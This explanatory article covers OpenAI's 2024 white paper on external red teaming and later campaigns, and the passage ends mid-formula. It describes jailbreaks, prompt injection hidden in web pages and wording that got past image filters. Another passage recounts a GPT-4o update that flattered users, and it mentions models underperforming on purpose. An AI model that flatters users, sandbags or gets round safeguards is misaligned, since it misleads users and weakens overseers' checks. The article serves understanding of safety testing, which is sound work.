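# OpenAI's 2024 white paper on external red teaming

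## What is external red teaming, and what did OpenAI publish about it?

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* is a white paper by Lama Ahmad, Sandhini Agarwal, Michael Lampe and Pamela Mishkin, which OpenAI published on 21 November 2024. It describes how OpenAI recruits people from outside the company to look for faults in its AI models before release and sometimes afterward. The paper later appeared on arXiv, a public preprint server.

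External red teaming is structured testing in which people outside the developer look for faults, dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards in an AI model or product. OpenAI uses "campaign" to mean one such effort with a defined scope, aimed at a particular model or system.

The four authors describe OpenAI's practices but did not run an experiment, such as giving the same model to employees and outsiders and counting what each group found. They go through the choices a company faces when planning a campaign, such as whom to invite and which version of the model to let them use, with examples from OpenAI's own work. They also list what can go wrong, and an appendix gives sample questions for each area of testing. The paper is good evidence of what OpenAI does, or at least of what it says it does, but much weaker evidence of how well those practices work.

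People involved in the programme wrote the white paper. Ahmad led OpenAI's red teaming, its work on third-party assessment and a scheme that gives researchers access to models, according to her speaker's biography for OpenAI's *Red Teaming AI Systems*, a talk she gave in 2024. She and Mishkin had also co-written the company's 2022 account of the risks of DALL-E 2, its image generator.

OpenAI released a companion paper the same day, *Diverse And Effective Red Teaming With Auto-Generated Rewards And Multi-Step Reinforcement Learning*. It is a conventional research study on how to get an AI model to generate varied, successful attacks on another model. OpenAI announced both papers in a post, *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), which presents the two kinds of work as complementary.

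### What the term means

Red teaming began as a military exercise. During the Cold War, the US armed forces appointed "enemy" teams to attack their own plans and defences and find weaknesses before a real opponent did, as WTOP's *America 250* (2026) recounts. The idea then spread to computer security. The *red team* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a red team as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation's security, while a "blue team" defends it.

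In her 2024 talk, Ahmad traced OpenAI's practice to cybersecurity too, but OpenAI's summary makes clear that the practice had already broadened. Testers look for harmful outputs under normal use as well as under attack. For example, a physician who asks an ordinary clinical question and gets an invented citation has found a fault without attacking the model.

In a footnote to its *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, OpenAI acknowledged that the term "red team" causes confusion and said it was working towards clearer language, partly to avoid giving false assurance. It kept the term in that document for simplicity and because its collaborators already used it. Twenty months later, OpenAI still used the term in the title of the white paper.

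Ahmad and her co-authors took their formal definition from US President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, printed in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...". According to the order, such testing often happens in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer, and the testers mostly use adversarial methods. The flaws include discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and openings for misuse. OpenAI's GPT-4 card, published seven months before the order, had already borrowed a definition from earlier work that begins almost identically, with "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities".

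The definition can be read in different ways. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI hacking in the White House's executive order* points out that it is broader than the security sense of red teaming, since the testing need not concern security or be adversarial. In *AI Red Teaming*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines AI red teaming as third-party evaluation, which would make "external red teaming" redundant. OpenAI needs the adjective because it also counts testing by its own employees as red teaming.

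Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, two months after the white paper came out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry still includes the order's core sentence, taken from one of the institute's own guidance documents. Trump's own order on advanced models, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not use the term, and neither it nor his accord with six AI companies obliges OpenAI to let outside testers in. Trump's order directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme through which developers can give the government early access to models with strong cyber capabilities, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The accord, which OpenAI and five other companies signed with Trump on 29 September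 2026, calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator but creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Red teaming can be manual, automated or a mix of the two. In manual red teaming, people write the inputs and read the outputs themselves. In automated red teaming, an AI model generates the attacks. This produces far more of them, though OpenAI concedes that automated methods have tended either to repeat known attacks or to come up with new ones that fail. Most of the white paper is about testing by people, but OpenAI says it engages outside experts for both manual and automated red teaming.

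### OpenAI's outside testing before the paper

OpenAI's red teaming was mostly internal until DALL-E 2. In February 2022, before releasing the model, the company invited 23 external researchers to find as many flaws in it as they could, according to a press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

OpenAI's red teaming of GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023, was a larger effort. The model finished training in August 2022, and that month OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50. Their fields included chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law, education and economics. The work took six months, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023), and one tester, the chemical engineer Andrew White, used the model to suggest a new nerve agent.

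These testers worked with different versions of GPT-4. Developers save versions of a model along the way, called snapshots or checkpoints, and these can behave very differently. One snapshot, GPT-4-early, followed instructions but had minimal safeguards. Other versions already had some of the planned safeguards, or mitigations. Some mitigations are built into the model, such as training it to refuse requests for illicit advice, and others are applied around it, such as filters, monitoring and account bans. OpenAI did not centre its analysis on the base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests, because the domain experts found it hard to use effectively.

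OpenAI ran the testing in rounds. It started with a guess about which areas carried the highest risk, had people test those areas, then revised the guess and repeated the process as it added new layers of mitigation. A fault found in GPT-4-early might well have disappeared by launch, and OpenAI said the launch version behaved much more safely in most cases.

OpenAI said it chose the 50-odd experts for their research or experience in the risk areas, which favoured people with advanced degrees or industry careers. Most also had ties to English-speaking Western countries. The company thought these backgrounds had probably affected how the experts interpreted risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. It also thought its recruitment favoured risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. This is a weakness in a programme meant to catch what insiders overlook, because a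 chemist from an American university will know things that OpenAI's engineers don't, but may well share many of their assumptions about which risks matter.

Alongside these individuals, an outside organisation called the Alignment Research Center made a preliminary evaluation of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concluded that it probably could not yet. This work is closer to what OpenAI now calls third-party assessment, in which an outside organisation evaluates a claim about a model's capabilities or safeguards. The white paper lists third-party assessments as a separate tool from red teaming.

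The public learned about this through a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests and known risks. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a typical example, describes the external expert red teaming, the company's evaluations of key risks, and the mitigations it put in place.

Up to this point OpenAI had recruited testers ahead of each major release. In 2023 it put out an open call for a Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of experts who could help at any stage of a model's development. It listed more than two dozen fields, from anthropology to steganography (hiding messages inside other messages), and applicants did not need experience with AI. OpenAI would pay members for their work, usually under a non-disclosure agreement, and a member might work as little as five hours a year. It would select members for each project, so none should expect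 to test every new model. OpenAI gave priority to geographic spread and counted fluency in more than one language in an applicant's favour, which looks like a response to the narrow range of testers it had acknowledged in the GPT-4 card. Applications closed on 1 December 2023.

For GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could take in and produce speech, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red teamers, starting from early checkpoints, according to its *GPT-4o System Card*. That was up from 23 testers about two years earlier, though headcount is a poor measure of effort because one person may work five hours and another several months. The latest campaign when the white paper came out was for the o1 family of models. Its testers tried jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent), asked for help with planning real-world attacks, and looked at the natural sciences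 and the models' ability to do AI research.

### What the outsiders are for

Ahmad and her co-authors give four reasons for bringing in outside testers: to discover new risks, stress-test mitigations, add domain expertise, and get an independent assessment.

New abilities tend to bring new risks. When OpenAI gave GPT-4o the ability to speak, testers found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked. A model that only writes text can't do this, so people designing tests for earlier text-only models would have had no reason to check for it.

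In stress-testing, the developer already knows the risk and has built mitigations against it, and the testers try to get past them. The version of the model they test has to suit the purpose of the testing. An early version without safeguards can show what the model is capable of, but the developer can learn almost nothing from it about gaps in mitigations that haven't been added yet.

The main argument for using domain experts is that judging a model's answer is harder than eliciting it. Anybody can ask a model about a chemical synthesis, but it takes a chemist to tell whether the reply would help someone make a weapon or is confident nonsense. The sample questions in the appendix follow the same reasoning. Testers in the natural sciences are to consider where the model meaningfully changes the speed, accuracy, cost or expertise that a task requires, and testers in medicine and law look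 for overconfidence and made-up citations.

Independent assessment differs from the other reasons for external red teaming because a company cannot provide it in-house, though it could in principle hire its own chemists and jailbreakers. The authors expect red teaming to strengthen the legitimacy of AI risk assessments and public trust in them. How far it can do so depends much more on the testers' relationship with OpenAI than on their skill. When OpenAI launched the network, it described the work as a complement to third-party audits and other practices whose rules are set outside the company.

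According to OpenAI's white paper, people are most useful where no reliable benchmark exists yet. A benchmark, like any automated evaluation, consists of a fixed set of test inputs and a scoring rule, which a developer can easily rerun on each new model. For GPT-4, OpenAI built evaluations of this kind for hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice. It wrote prompts meant to draw out such content and labelled the replies using classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and human analysis, so it could compare successive snapshots of the model during training. But someone must first decide what to ask and what counts as a bad answer, and nobody has done that for an ability that appeared last month. A person can still notice that a reply is odd, follow it up, and work out afterwards what was wrong with it.

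The prompts that human red teamers write can become the start of an automated evaluation. Experts' time is then more useful on problems that nobody can yet score. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* presents this division of labour as provisional and predicts that the value of different methods will keep shifting as AI models become better tools for red teaming.

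## How does the paper say to choose testers, set their access and run a campaign?

Ahmad and colleagues describe a campaign that begins with OpenAI staff deciding what they want to find out about a model, before they invite anyone to test it. Staff then choose the testers, which version of the model to give them, and how the testers will report back.

### Deciding what to test

OpenAI's staff begin with a threat model, a description of who might cause what harm, to whom and how. They draw on early test results, areas where they expect the model to have improved, past problems with content policy, and how people will probably use the product. They also consider outside events, such as the many elections in 2024, an example the company gave in its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024).

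Ideally, each area of testing comes with an answer to the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" If a model can shop online, for example, users could lose money to a fraudster who hides instructions for the model in a web page. They could also lose money because the model orders twelve kettles instead of two, with no attacker involved. Both risks fall under "tool use" in the paper's appendix, where the examples include purchases and financial transactions. But testing for the fraud calls for someone who breaks into software professionally, while testing for mistaken orders mostly calls for people who shop.

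The appendix covers 16 areas. Under politics and elections, testers consider whether the model could help plan a campaign, target voters or forecast public opinion. Under bias and fairness, they look for prejudice by race, religion or political affiliation, particularly if someone used the model for hiring or credit decisions. Under situational awareness and autonomous replication, they look for signs that the model could copy itself. The entry on violence and self-harm only concerns whether the model refuses.

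Ahmad and colleagues also introduce the appendix as a guide to threat models, but its entries are questions, so whoever plans the campaign still has to work out whether there is an attacker and, if so, who it is.

OpenAI staff set the first priorities because they see the early results and know how they built the model. An internal red team may also test the model first to show external testers where to look. The external testers then refine the priorities or add to them. However, OpenAI recruits testers to fit its initial priorities, so it may never invite an expert in a field it overlooked who could have widened the scope.

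### Choosing the testers

OpenAI's campaigns for GPT-4 and DALL-E 3 show how a campaign's goals determine who takes part. For GPT-4, the company prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's capacity to act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it had more use for experience with misleading images and with how images represent different groups of people. The DALL-E 3 campaign also considered biological, chemical and weapons risks, but it did not focus on self-replication or tool use, because OpenAI judged that an image generator made no meaningful difference to the risks from either.

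Ahmad and colleagues also say that a team might need to vary in age, gender, education, location and language. OpenAI counts people whose knowledge comes from lived experience as experts. In its submission to NIST, it gives the example of testing GPT-4's image-reading version for people with low vision, which requires a tester who understands how they would use the product. When OpenAI recruited for its Red Teaming Network, it also wanted people with a passion for AI safety and no conflicts of interest.

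Testers can be individuals, academic groups or specialist companies, and the paper also mentions public contests with prizes. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts reports of serious abuse and safety risks even when they involve no security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). A bounty avoids the invitation problem because testers choose themselves, at least for products the public can already use.

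### Choosing the version

The version of the model that testers use limits what they can find. Ahmad and colleagues compare four kinds of access, which differ mainly in how many mitigations are in place.

| What testers use | What it can reveal | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| A snapshot before release, without mitigations | New abilities at an early stage, and the risks they carry before anyone adds safeguards | The model's full abilities, because such versions are harder to use; the safety of the final product |
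| A version before release, with partial mitigations | Whether safeguards trained into the model, such as refusals, hold up; abilities that later training has added | The effect of safeguards that OpenAI has yet to add |
| A version before release, with mitigations both in the model and around it | Whether filters and other outer safeguards work | Protections that may start only at launch, such as policy enforcement and the detection of abuse |
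| The released product | How the whole system behaves in practice, including its tools and the enforcement of rules | Nothing about the current product, but any fault comes to light after users have had access |

Testing a version without mitigations can make a model look less capable than it is, even though no safeguards block the search for dangerous abilities. GPT-4's testers found the base model hard to use because OpenAI teaches a model to follow instructions only in post-training, the later stage in which it also trains refusals. A chemist who gets a rambling answer from an early snapshot can't easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is just failing to follow instructions.

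Exam results for GPT-4 suggest that a model often has the knowledge before post-training. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI compared the model before and after post-training with human feedback. The average score on the multiple-choice parts of its exams barely changed, from 73.7% to 74.0%. Scores on single exams changed more. The score on a chemistry olympiad paper rose from 51.7% to 63.3%, though that is only about seven questions out of 60. OpenAI found it hard to compare the two versions fairly on free-response questions, because its method probably favoured the one that could follow instructions. A red teamer's conversation with a model is much more like a free-response question than a multiple-choice one, so testers who have only an early snapshot are likely to underestimate what the finished model will do for people.

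An early snapshot can also make the product seem more or less safe than it will be. It may comply with requests that the released model will refuse, as GPT-4-early did, or it may look harmless because OpenAI hasn't yet connected it to the web or improved its reasoning. So testers may see several versions during one campaign, as they did for GPT-4. OpenAI told NIST that it brings testers in as early as is reasonable, so that their findings can shape the mitigations.

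Testers can send inputs to all these versions and read the outputs, but they can't see inside the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call this black-box access. In grey-box access, an evaluator can see some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability, though it somewhat weakens security and takes staff time. Ahmad and colleagues accept that deeper access may help draw out a model's full abilities, but consider their own four levels effective for assessing the risks of release.

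Charnock and colleagues also treat information and time as parts of access, but the 2024 table omits both. Two teams with the same snapshot would fall in the same row even if one had four days and no background, while the other had a month and OpenAI's internal test results. The second team would have a far better chance of finding problems.

### Instructions, interfaces and records

Once testers have a version of the model, they need instructions, which may cover its known strengths and weaknesses, its existing safeguards, the areas that matter most, and how to write up results. When OpenAI wants to discover new risks, it often keeps the instructions open-ended. More structured testing can specify the areas, the threat models and the format of the findings in advance. Open-ended testing is better for finding unexpected risks, but its results are harder to compare because testers may try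 different things.

OpenAI has used three kinds of interface. An API, through which software sends requests to a model, lets testers run many prompts by script but requires some technical skill. A consumer product such as ChatGPT shows testers what ordinary users will see. A platform built for collecting feedback can display several replies side by side and ask set questions about each. The design affects what testers find, because they explore more freely in a chat window, while a data-labelling form directs them to particular tasks and produces tidier data. The choice of interface can also change the safeguards testers face. DALL-E 3 testers used both the API and ChatGPT, which in some cases had different mitigations, so the same request could produce different results.

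A campaign can combine open exploration with a fixed format. To test GPT-5's reasoning model, OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security to judge how useful it would be for planning violent attacks. The testers chose what to try, and their interface showed replies from the new model and the older o3 side by side, without naming either. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), they rated the new model's replies as safer about 65% of the time, but this comparison doesn't measure how dangerous either model is.

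OpenAI tells each tester to document findings, usually in a set format. The record commonly contains the prompt and the reply (or the whole conversation), a category, a risk level such as low, medium or high, and notes on how the tester chose that level.

In an invented example, a tester asks a model how long to boil an egg in a mountain hut at 3,000 metres. The model gives the usual time at sea level and wrongly adds that altitude makes no difference. Water boils at about 90°C at that height, so the egg cooks more slowly. The tester pastes in the question and the full reply, files the finding under overconfident factual errors, and rates it low. In the notes, the tester explains that the worst outcome here is a runny egg, but that the same mistake in an answer about sterilising jars could make somebody ill. Without the notes, whoever reads the record at OpenAI would see only a trivial mistake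 about boiling an egg.

The paper's list of common elements does not include the model version or the number of attempts, though OpenAI's platforms may well log these automatically. Both details matter because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and getting one bad reply in twenty tries is a different finding from getting one every time. Ratings are also hard to standardise. Another tester might rate the egg as medium because of the jars. In September 2026, OpenAI was still working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

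### The GPT-4o campaign

The GPT-4o campaign, for example, involved more than 100 external testers, who spoke 45 languages between them and came from 29 countries, according to OpenAI. They tested successive snapshots of the model in four phases from early March to late June 2024.

| Phase | Testers | Version | What the model took in and produced | How testers used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints still in development | Audio and text in, audio and text out | Internal tool, single exchanges |
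| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early mitigations | Audio, images and text in, audio and text out | Internal tool, single exchanges and longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | Checkpoints and candidates for release, with improved mitigations | Audio, images and text in and out | Internal tool, longer conversations |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Audio and video in, audio out | iPhone app, live conversation |

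The phases had 170 places in total, so some people probably took part in more than one. OpenAI used a small group while the model was at an early stage and brought in larger groups once there were more mitigations to test. Testers used the real app only in the final phase, when they could talk to the model much as a customer would, then review and label the conversation in an internal tool. Throughout, OpenAI asked testers to explore the model's abilities, look for new risks and stress-test mitigations as they developed, with most attention to speech.

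The testers reported 26 fields of expertise, from biometrics to child safety. These are the same fields listed in OpenAI's 2023 call for its Red Teaming Network, which suggests that the company drew on the network or at least reused its categories. The range was wide, but OpenAI had drawn up the list well before it had this model to test.

### What the paper leaves open, and what OpenAI has changed

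Ahmad and colleagues call for fair compensation, partly because the work can harm testers, but they don't say how much to pay. They also don't say how many testers a campaign needs or how long it should last, so a company that wanted to copy the method would have to guess at its cost.

According to later documents, more than 400 external testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5, or roughly 12 hours each on average, though individual hours probably varied widely. As part of this work, two outside groups searched for two weeks for prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. OpenAI grouped the GPT-5 campaigns by whether testers used the model on an internal research platform, through the API, or in ChatGPT. OpenAI meant each campaign to provide evidence about a specific hypothesis on the model's safety, much as the 2024 paper recommends.

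OpenAI has kept the basic arrangement. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) still named the Red Teaming Network as the company's source of outside experts. In September 2026, OpenAI was still using external red teaming, along with automated attacks and repeat tests of known jailbreaks, on Astra, the first model it had rated as critical for cybersecurity. It left the details of its cyber safeguard testing to the model's system card.

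OpenAI has changed how it categorizes external testing more than how it carries it out. Its November 2025 post *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* describes three forms of third-party assessment and treats them all as separate from red teaming.

- **Independent evaluations:** an outside organisation applies its own methods to reach a judgement about a particular ability, such as whether a model can carry out cyberattacks.
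- **Methodology reviews:** outsiders examine OpenAI's own tests. The company used this for gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and retrain. OpenAI had deliberately trained it towards dangerous abilities to see how far a malicious user could get, and few organisations could have repeated such a large experiment. The reviewers spent several weeks on the methods and results instead, and OpenAI published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected others.
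- **Expert probing:** specialists try the model on realistic tasks and answer a survey. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, they devised their own biology scenarios and scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves, compared with a novice.

On this account, red teaming is for stress-testing particular safeguards and gathering data for evaluations, which is narrower than what Ahmad and colleagues described. Scientists who examined the o1 models' ability to develop biology protocols counted as red teamers in 2024, but a year later they would fit better under expert probing. So would the 25 people who studied attack planning with GPT-5, although OpenAI had called their work red teaming only three months before. Comparisons of how much red teaming OpenAI did in different years are unreliable because the same work may appear under another name.

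Some assessors also received deeper access than the 2024 table lists. The biology specialists used a "helpful-only" model, which OpenAI had trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. This largely solves the problem with early snapshots, because the model follows instructions well and refusals don't mask its abilities. Several organisations could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which can show whether it is underperforming on purpose. OpenAI made these exceptions for tests that needed them. By default, it gives assessors models that are intended for the public or ready for production. It offers to pay all assessors, in money or in credit for using its models, and payment doesn't depend on the result.

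Test records have also had to grow, as Ahmad and colleagues expected, because a prompt and a reply can't capture how a model works through a long task with several tools. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) concentrates on the "harness", meaning the prompts, tools, memory and other software around a model that let it carry out a task. A harness that saves progress and retries failed steps may let a model finish a task it would never complete in a simpler one.

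Resources matter just as much. When the UK AI Security Institute raised a model's budget on simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A report that a model failed a task therefore means little unless it gives the token budget.

OpenAI wants evaluators to state what claim they are testing, which tools and safeguards the system had, how they tried to draw out its abilities, how many attempts they made, and how much time and money they spent. It also wants them to check for misleading results, such as a refusal that looks like inability or a high score that the model got by exploiting the scoring. For tests of safeguards, it recommends matching the effort to the attacker being considered, since testers can miss a serious attack if their budget is too small or make an unlikely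 one look like a pressing danger if it is too large.

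## What happens to the findings, and what can they not show?

When a campaign ends, OpenAI's staff review the testers' records and decide what counts as a fault, which Ahmad and colleagues describe as a key challenge. Staff check whether an existing policy covers each example and, if so, whether the model broke it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write a new one or change how they want the model to behave. They draw on OpenAI's rules for users, its moderation filter and its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should act.

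Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and staff may disagree about what is acceptable. Staff make the decision. Some findings have little to do with harmful content, such as the finding that a model works less well for some groups of users.

Staff can then turn a finding into an automated evaluation. An AI model writes many variants of the testers' prompts, and a classifier scores the tested model's replies. For the earlier example of the egg boiled at 3,000 metres, a model could write 200 similar questions about other foods and altitudes, and a classifier could check whether each answer allows for the lower boiling point. Without the variants, OpenAI might fix the answer about eggs but miss the same mistake in answers about potatoes.

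A finding can also show that a subject needs a new kind of test. GPT-4's testers found that the model could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. OpenAI then studied whether the model could encrypt or compress a message that another model could read.

### DALL-E 3

When someone uses DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT, GPT-4 reads the request and either refuses it or writes a more detailed prompt for the image generator. Testers found gaps involving misleading images, sexually explicit images and self-harm. They could also get pictures of public figures without naming them, according to OpenAI. Testers of the DALL-E systems also found that a certain kind of wording got past the company's filters for sexual content, and OpenAI strengthened its defences before release.

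OpenAI picked some of these areas for automated evaluations. GPT-4 used the testers' prompts to generate a larger set, and a GPT-4 classifier checked how the language model handled each one. To pass, the language model had to refuse a forbidden request or rewrite it to comply with policy before DALL-E 3 generated an image.

This test takes little work because nobody has to look at an image, but it misses harmless prompts that produce bad images. Early versions of DALL-E 3 sometimes made suggestive pictures in response to innocent requests, so OpenAI also tested the images themselves. To check for public figures, it used 500 synthetic prompts, software that detected faces, a version of GPT-4 that identified them, and human reviewers. The share of images showing a public figure fell from 2.5% in the early version to zero at launch. On 500 early-user prompts that OpenAI had picked as likely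 to cause trouble, the share was still about 0.7%.

OpenAI's 2023 system card lists early users and GPT-4 as the two main sources of evaluation prompts and doesn't mention the red teamers' prompts. This is compatible with the white paper's account if GPT-4 worked from those prompts, but someone with only the card couldn't link any evaluation to a red teamer's finding.

The card also shows a risk in relying on testers' examples. OpenAI scored its classifier for sexual images on several datasets, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The first version scored 98.4 on a set labelled as red-team data but only 63.7 on data from early users. Later improvements raised the second score to 85.1 and barely changed the first. OpenAI doesn't explain how it assembled the sets, but the testers' examples seem to have been much easier to classify than what ordinary users produced.

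OpenAI used external testers' data again for DALL-E 3's successor, the image generator built into GPT-4o. The *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports how often the system avoided forbidden output and how often it fulfilled permitted requests. With filters alone, the scores were 95.5% and 94.1%. Adding the chat model's own refusals raised the first score to 97.1% but lowered the second to 85.6%, a drop that a test counting only forbidden images would have missed.

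### GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices

OpenAI's usual tests would not have caught GPT-4o imitating users' voices unprompted. Many of the company's speech evaluations converted written questions into audio and scored only the words of the reply, so a correct answer in the wrong voice would have passed.

The finding related to a known risk, since criminals could use voice imitation for fraud. But the users in these cases hadn't asked for an imitation, and nobody was trying to deceive them. OpenAI therefore also treated the finding as a question of how the assistant should behave, and decided that it should always use its preset voice.

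OpenAI added two mitigations. It trained the model on ideal replies in the approved voices, which it had created with voice actors. It also built a separate classifier that checks the audio as the model speaks and cuts off the output if the voice doesn't match the preset one.

OpenAI tested the classifier on recordings of its other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and a range of human speakers. The classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Its precision was 0.96 in English, so about four in every 100 alarms were false, and 0.95 in other languages. OpenAI acknowledged that some non-English conversations might end unnecessarily.

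The model could still slip into another voice, and OpenAI relied on the classifier to end the conversation when that happened. The classifier's perfect score is good evidence that it works on the kinds of recordings OpenAI collected, but real conversations may include voices and background noise that those recordings lack.

### Do findings affect release?

OpenAI fixed the voice problem and went ahead with the launch. Ahmad and colleagues describe red teaming as an input to risk assessment, but they don't give testers a veto or state how serious a finding must be to stop a release. They conclude that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and ways to hold someone accountable for the risks it uncovers.

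Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, had already looked at what companies do with such findings in six public cases, including GPT-4. Testers found problematic behaviour in all six, and none of the cases led the developer to decide against releasing the model. Fixing a fault and then releasing the model can be reasonable, but the developers often gave too little detail for outsiders to tell whether they had fixed it. Feffer and colleagues add that conflicting interests may keep employees from ever recommending that a launch be blocked, while outsiders who might recommend it usually have no power to block it.

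Developers can give quantitative results more weight than testers' doubts, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout, and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

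Before launch, some "expert testers" on OpenAI's own staff, not external red teamers, had said that the model felt slightly off, but they hadn't specifically identified sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' vague suspicion against these favourable results. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

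The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and user trials over the testers. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative. The case shows why it matters to turn findings into tests, since an impression without a score is easy to discount, but it doesn't show that OpenAI ignores outsiders.

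Testers also need enough time to form an impression. The Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that testers feared OpenAI was rushing out its technology without sufficient safeguards. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, cited eight people familiar with the matter who said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4.

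These accounts all come from one newspaper report based largely on unnamed sources, but the sources included people who did the testing. A large team can do many hours of testing in a week, so a short window doesn't necessarily mean little work. But it is much harder to shorten the sequence in which testers find a fault, OpenAI builds a mitigation, and testers try to defeat it.

OpenAI postponed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards against cyberattacks and unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, required stronger protection because Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Experts and automated benchmarks both contributed to that judgement. A threshold can therefore affect a release, but OpenAI wrote this one and decided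 when the model had met it, whereas Ahmad and colleagues had called for thresholds set by others.

OpenAI also used earlier findings to test Astra. It reran jailbreaks from previous testing periods to check that the new model and its safeguards still stopped them. Software engineers call this regression testing. The company also used requests from human red teaming to compare Astra with its predecessor, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Before then, OpenAI had already listed a set of jailbreak prompts from human red teamers among its standard evaluations.

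### Six limits of red teaming

Ahmad and colleagues list six limits, starting with how quickly results go out of date. The four phases of the GPT-4o campaign ended in June 2024, but OpenAI kept changing the model in ChatGPT. By May 2025, it had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. A finding from June 2024 might no longer apply, and the campaign could not have found a fault that appeared only in April 2025. Rerunning automated evaluations on each update helps with known problems, but it would not have caught the sycophancy that appeared that month.

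Red teaming also costs a lot of money and staff time, which may put it beyond smaller organisations. The remedy is to turn findings into evaluations wherever possible, so that one campaign keeps producing results. Ahmad and colleagues give no costs. Feffer and colleagues found no complete figures in their six cases either, although developers usually disclosed some costs for crowdsourced teams, such as hourly pay. Feffer's team argued that companies could publish full costs with relatively little risk, which would help outsiders plan their own tests.

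Red teaming can cause testers psychological harm, especially those from marginalised groups, because they have to think like attackers and read disturbing material. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent.

Some findings, such as new jailbreaks, are information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. Ahmad and colleagues recommend limiting who can see such findings and disclosing them responsibly. But other developers can't defend against an attack they haven't heard of. Feffer and colleagues found that only half of their cases included public examples of the harmful behaviour. They suggest that developers should at least say which important risks their testers did not examine.

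Early access can give testers an unfair advantage, because many are researchers or have business interests. Someone who sees a model months before a competitor could start a study or design a product around it. Ahmad and colleagues say this needs addressing but don't propose a solution.

As models improve, testers need more expertise to judge them. A chemistry student may spot a mistake in an undergraduate answer, but only a few specialists could assess a plausible new synthesis. Better safeguards also make jailbreaks harder to find, so the same number of hours may produce fewer findings. Readers could take that drop as a good sign about the model even if the testers ran out of time.

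OpenAI mentioned only three of these limits when it announced the paper: outdated results, information hazards and the need for greater expertise. It left out cost, harm to testers and unfair early access.

### How far automation can help

Automated red teaming is the most general remedy the white paper offers. It can spare people from reading some harmful material and leave experts more time for difficult cases.

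OpenAI's companion paper, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), addresses automated attackers' tendency to repeat themselves. Its method separates what an attack should achieve from how it achieves it. A language model first writes or extracts a varied list of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for judging success. A second model, the attacker, then learns by reinforcement learning, receiving a numerical reward for each attempt and adjusting its behaviour to get higher rewards.

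The attacker makes several attempts at each goal. After the first, its reward is roughly:

reward = success × novelty × brevity

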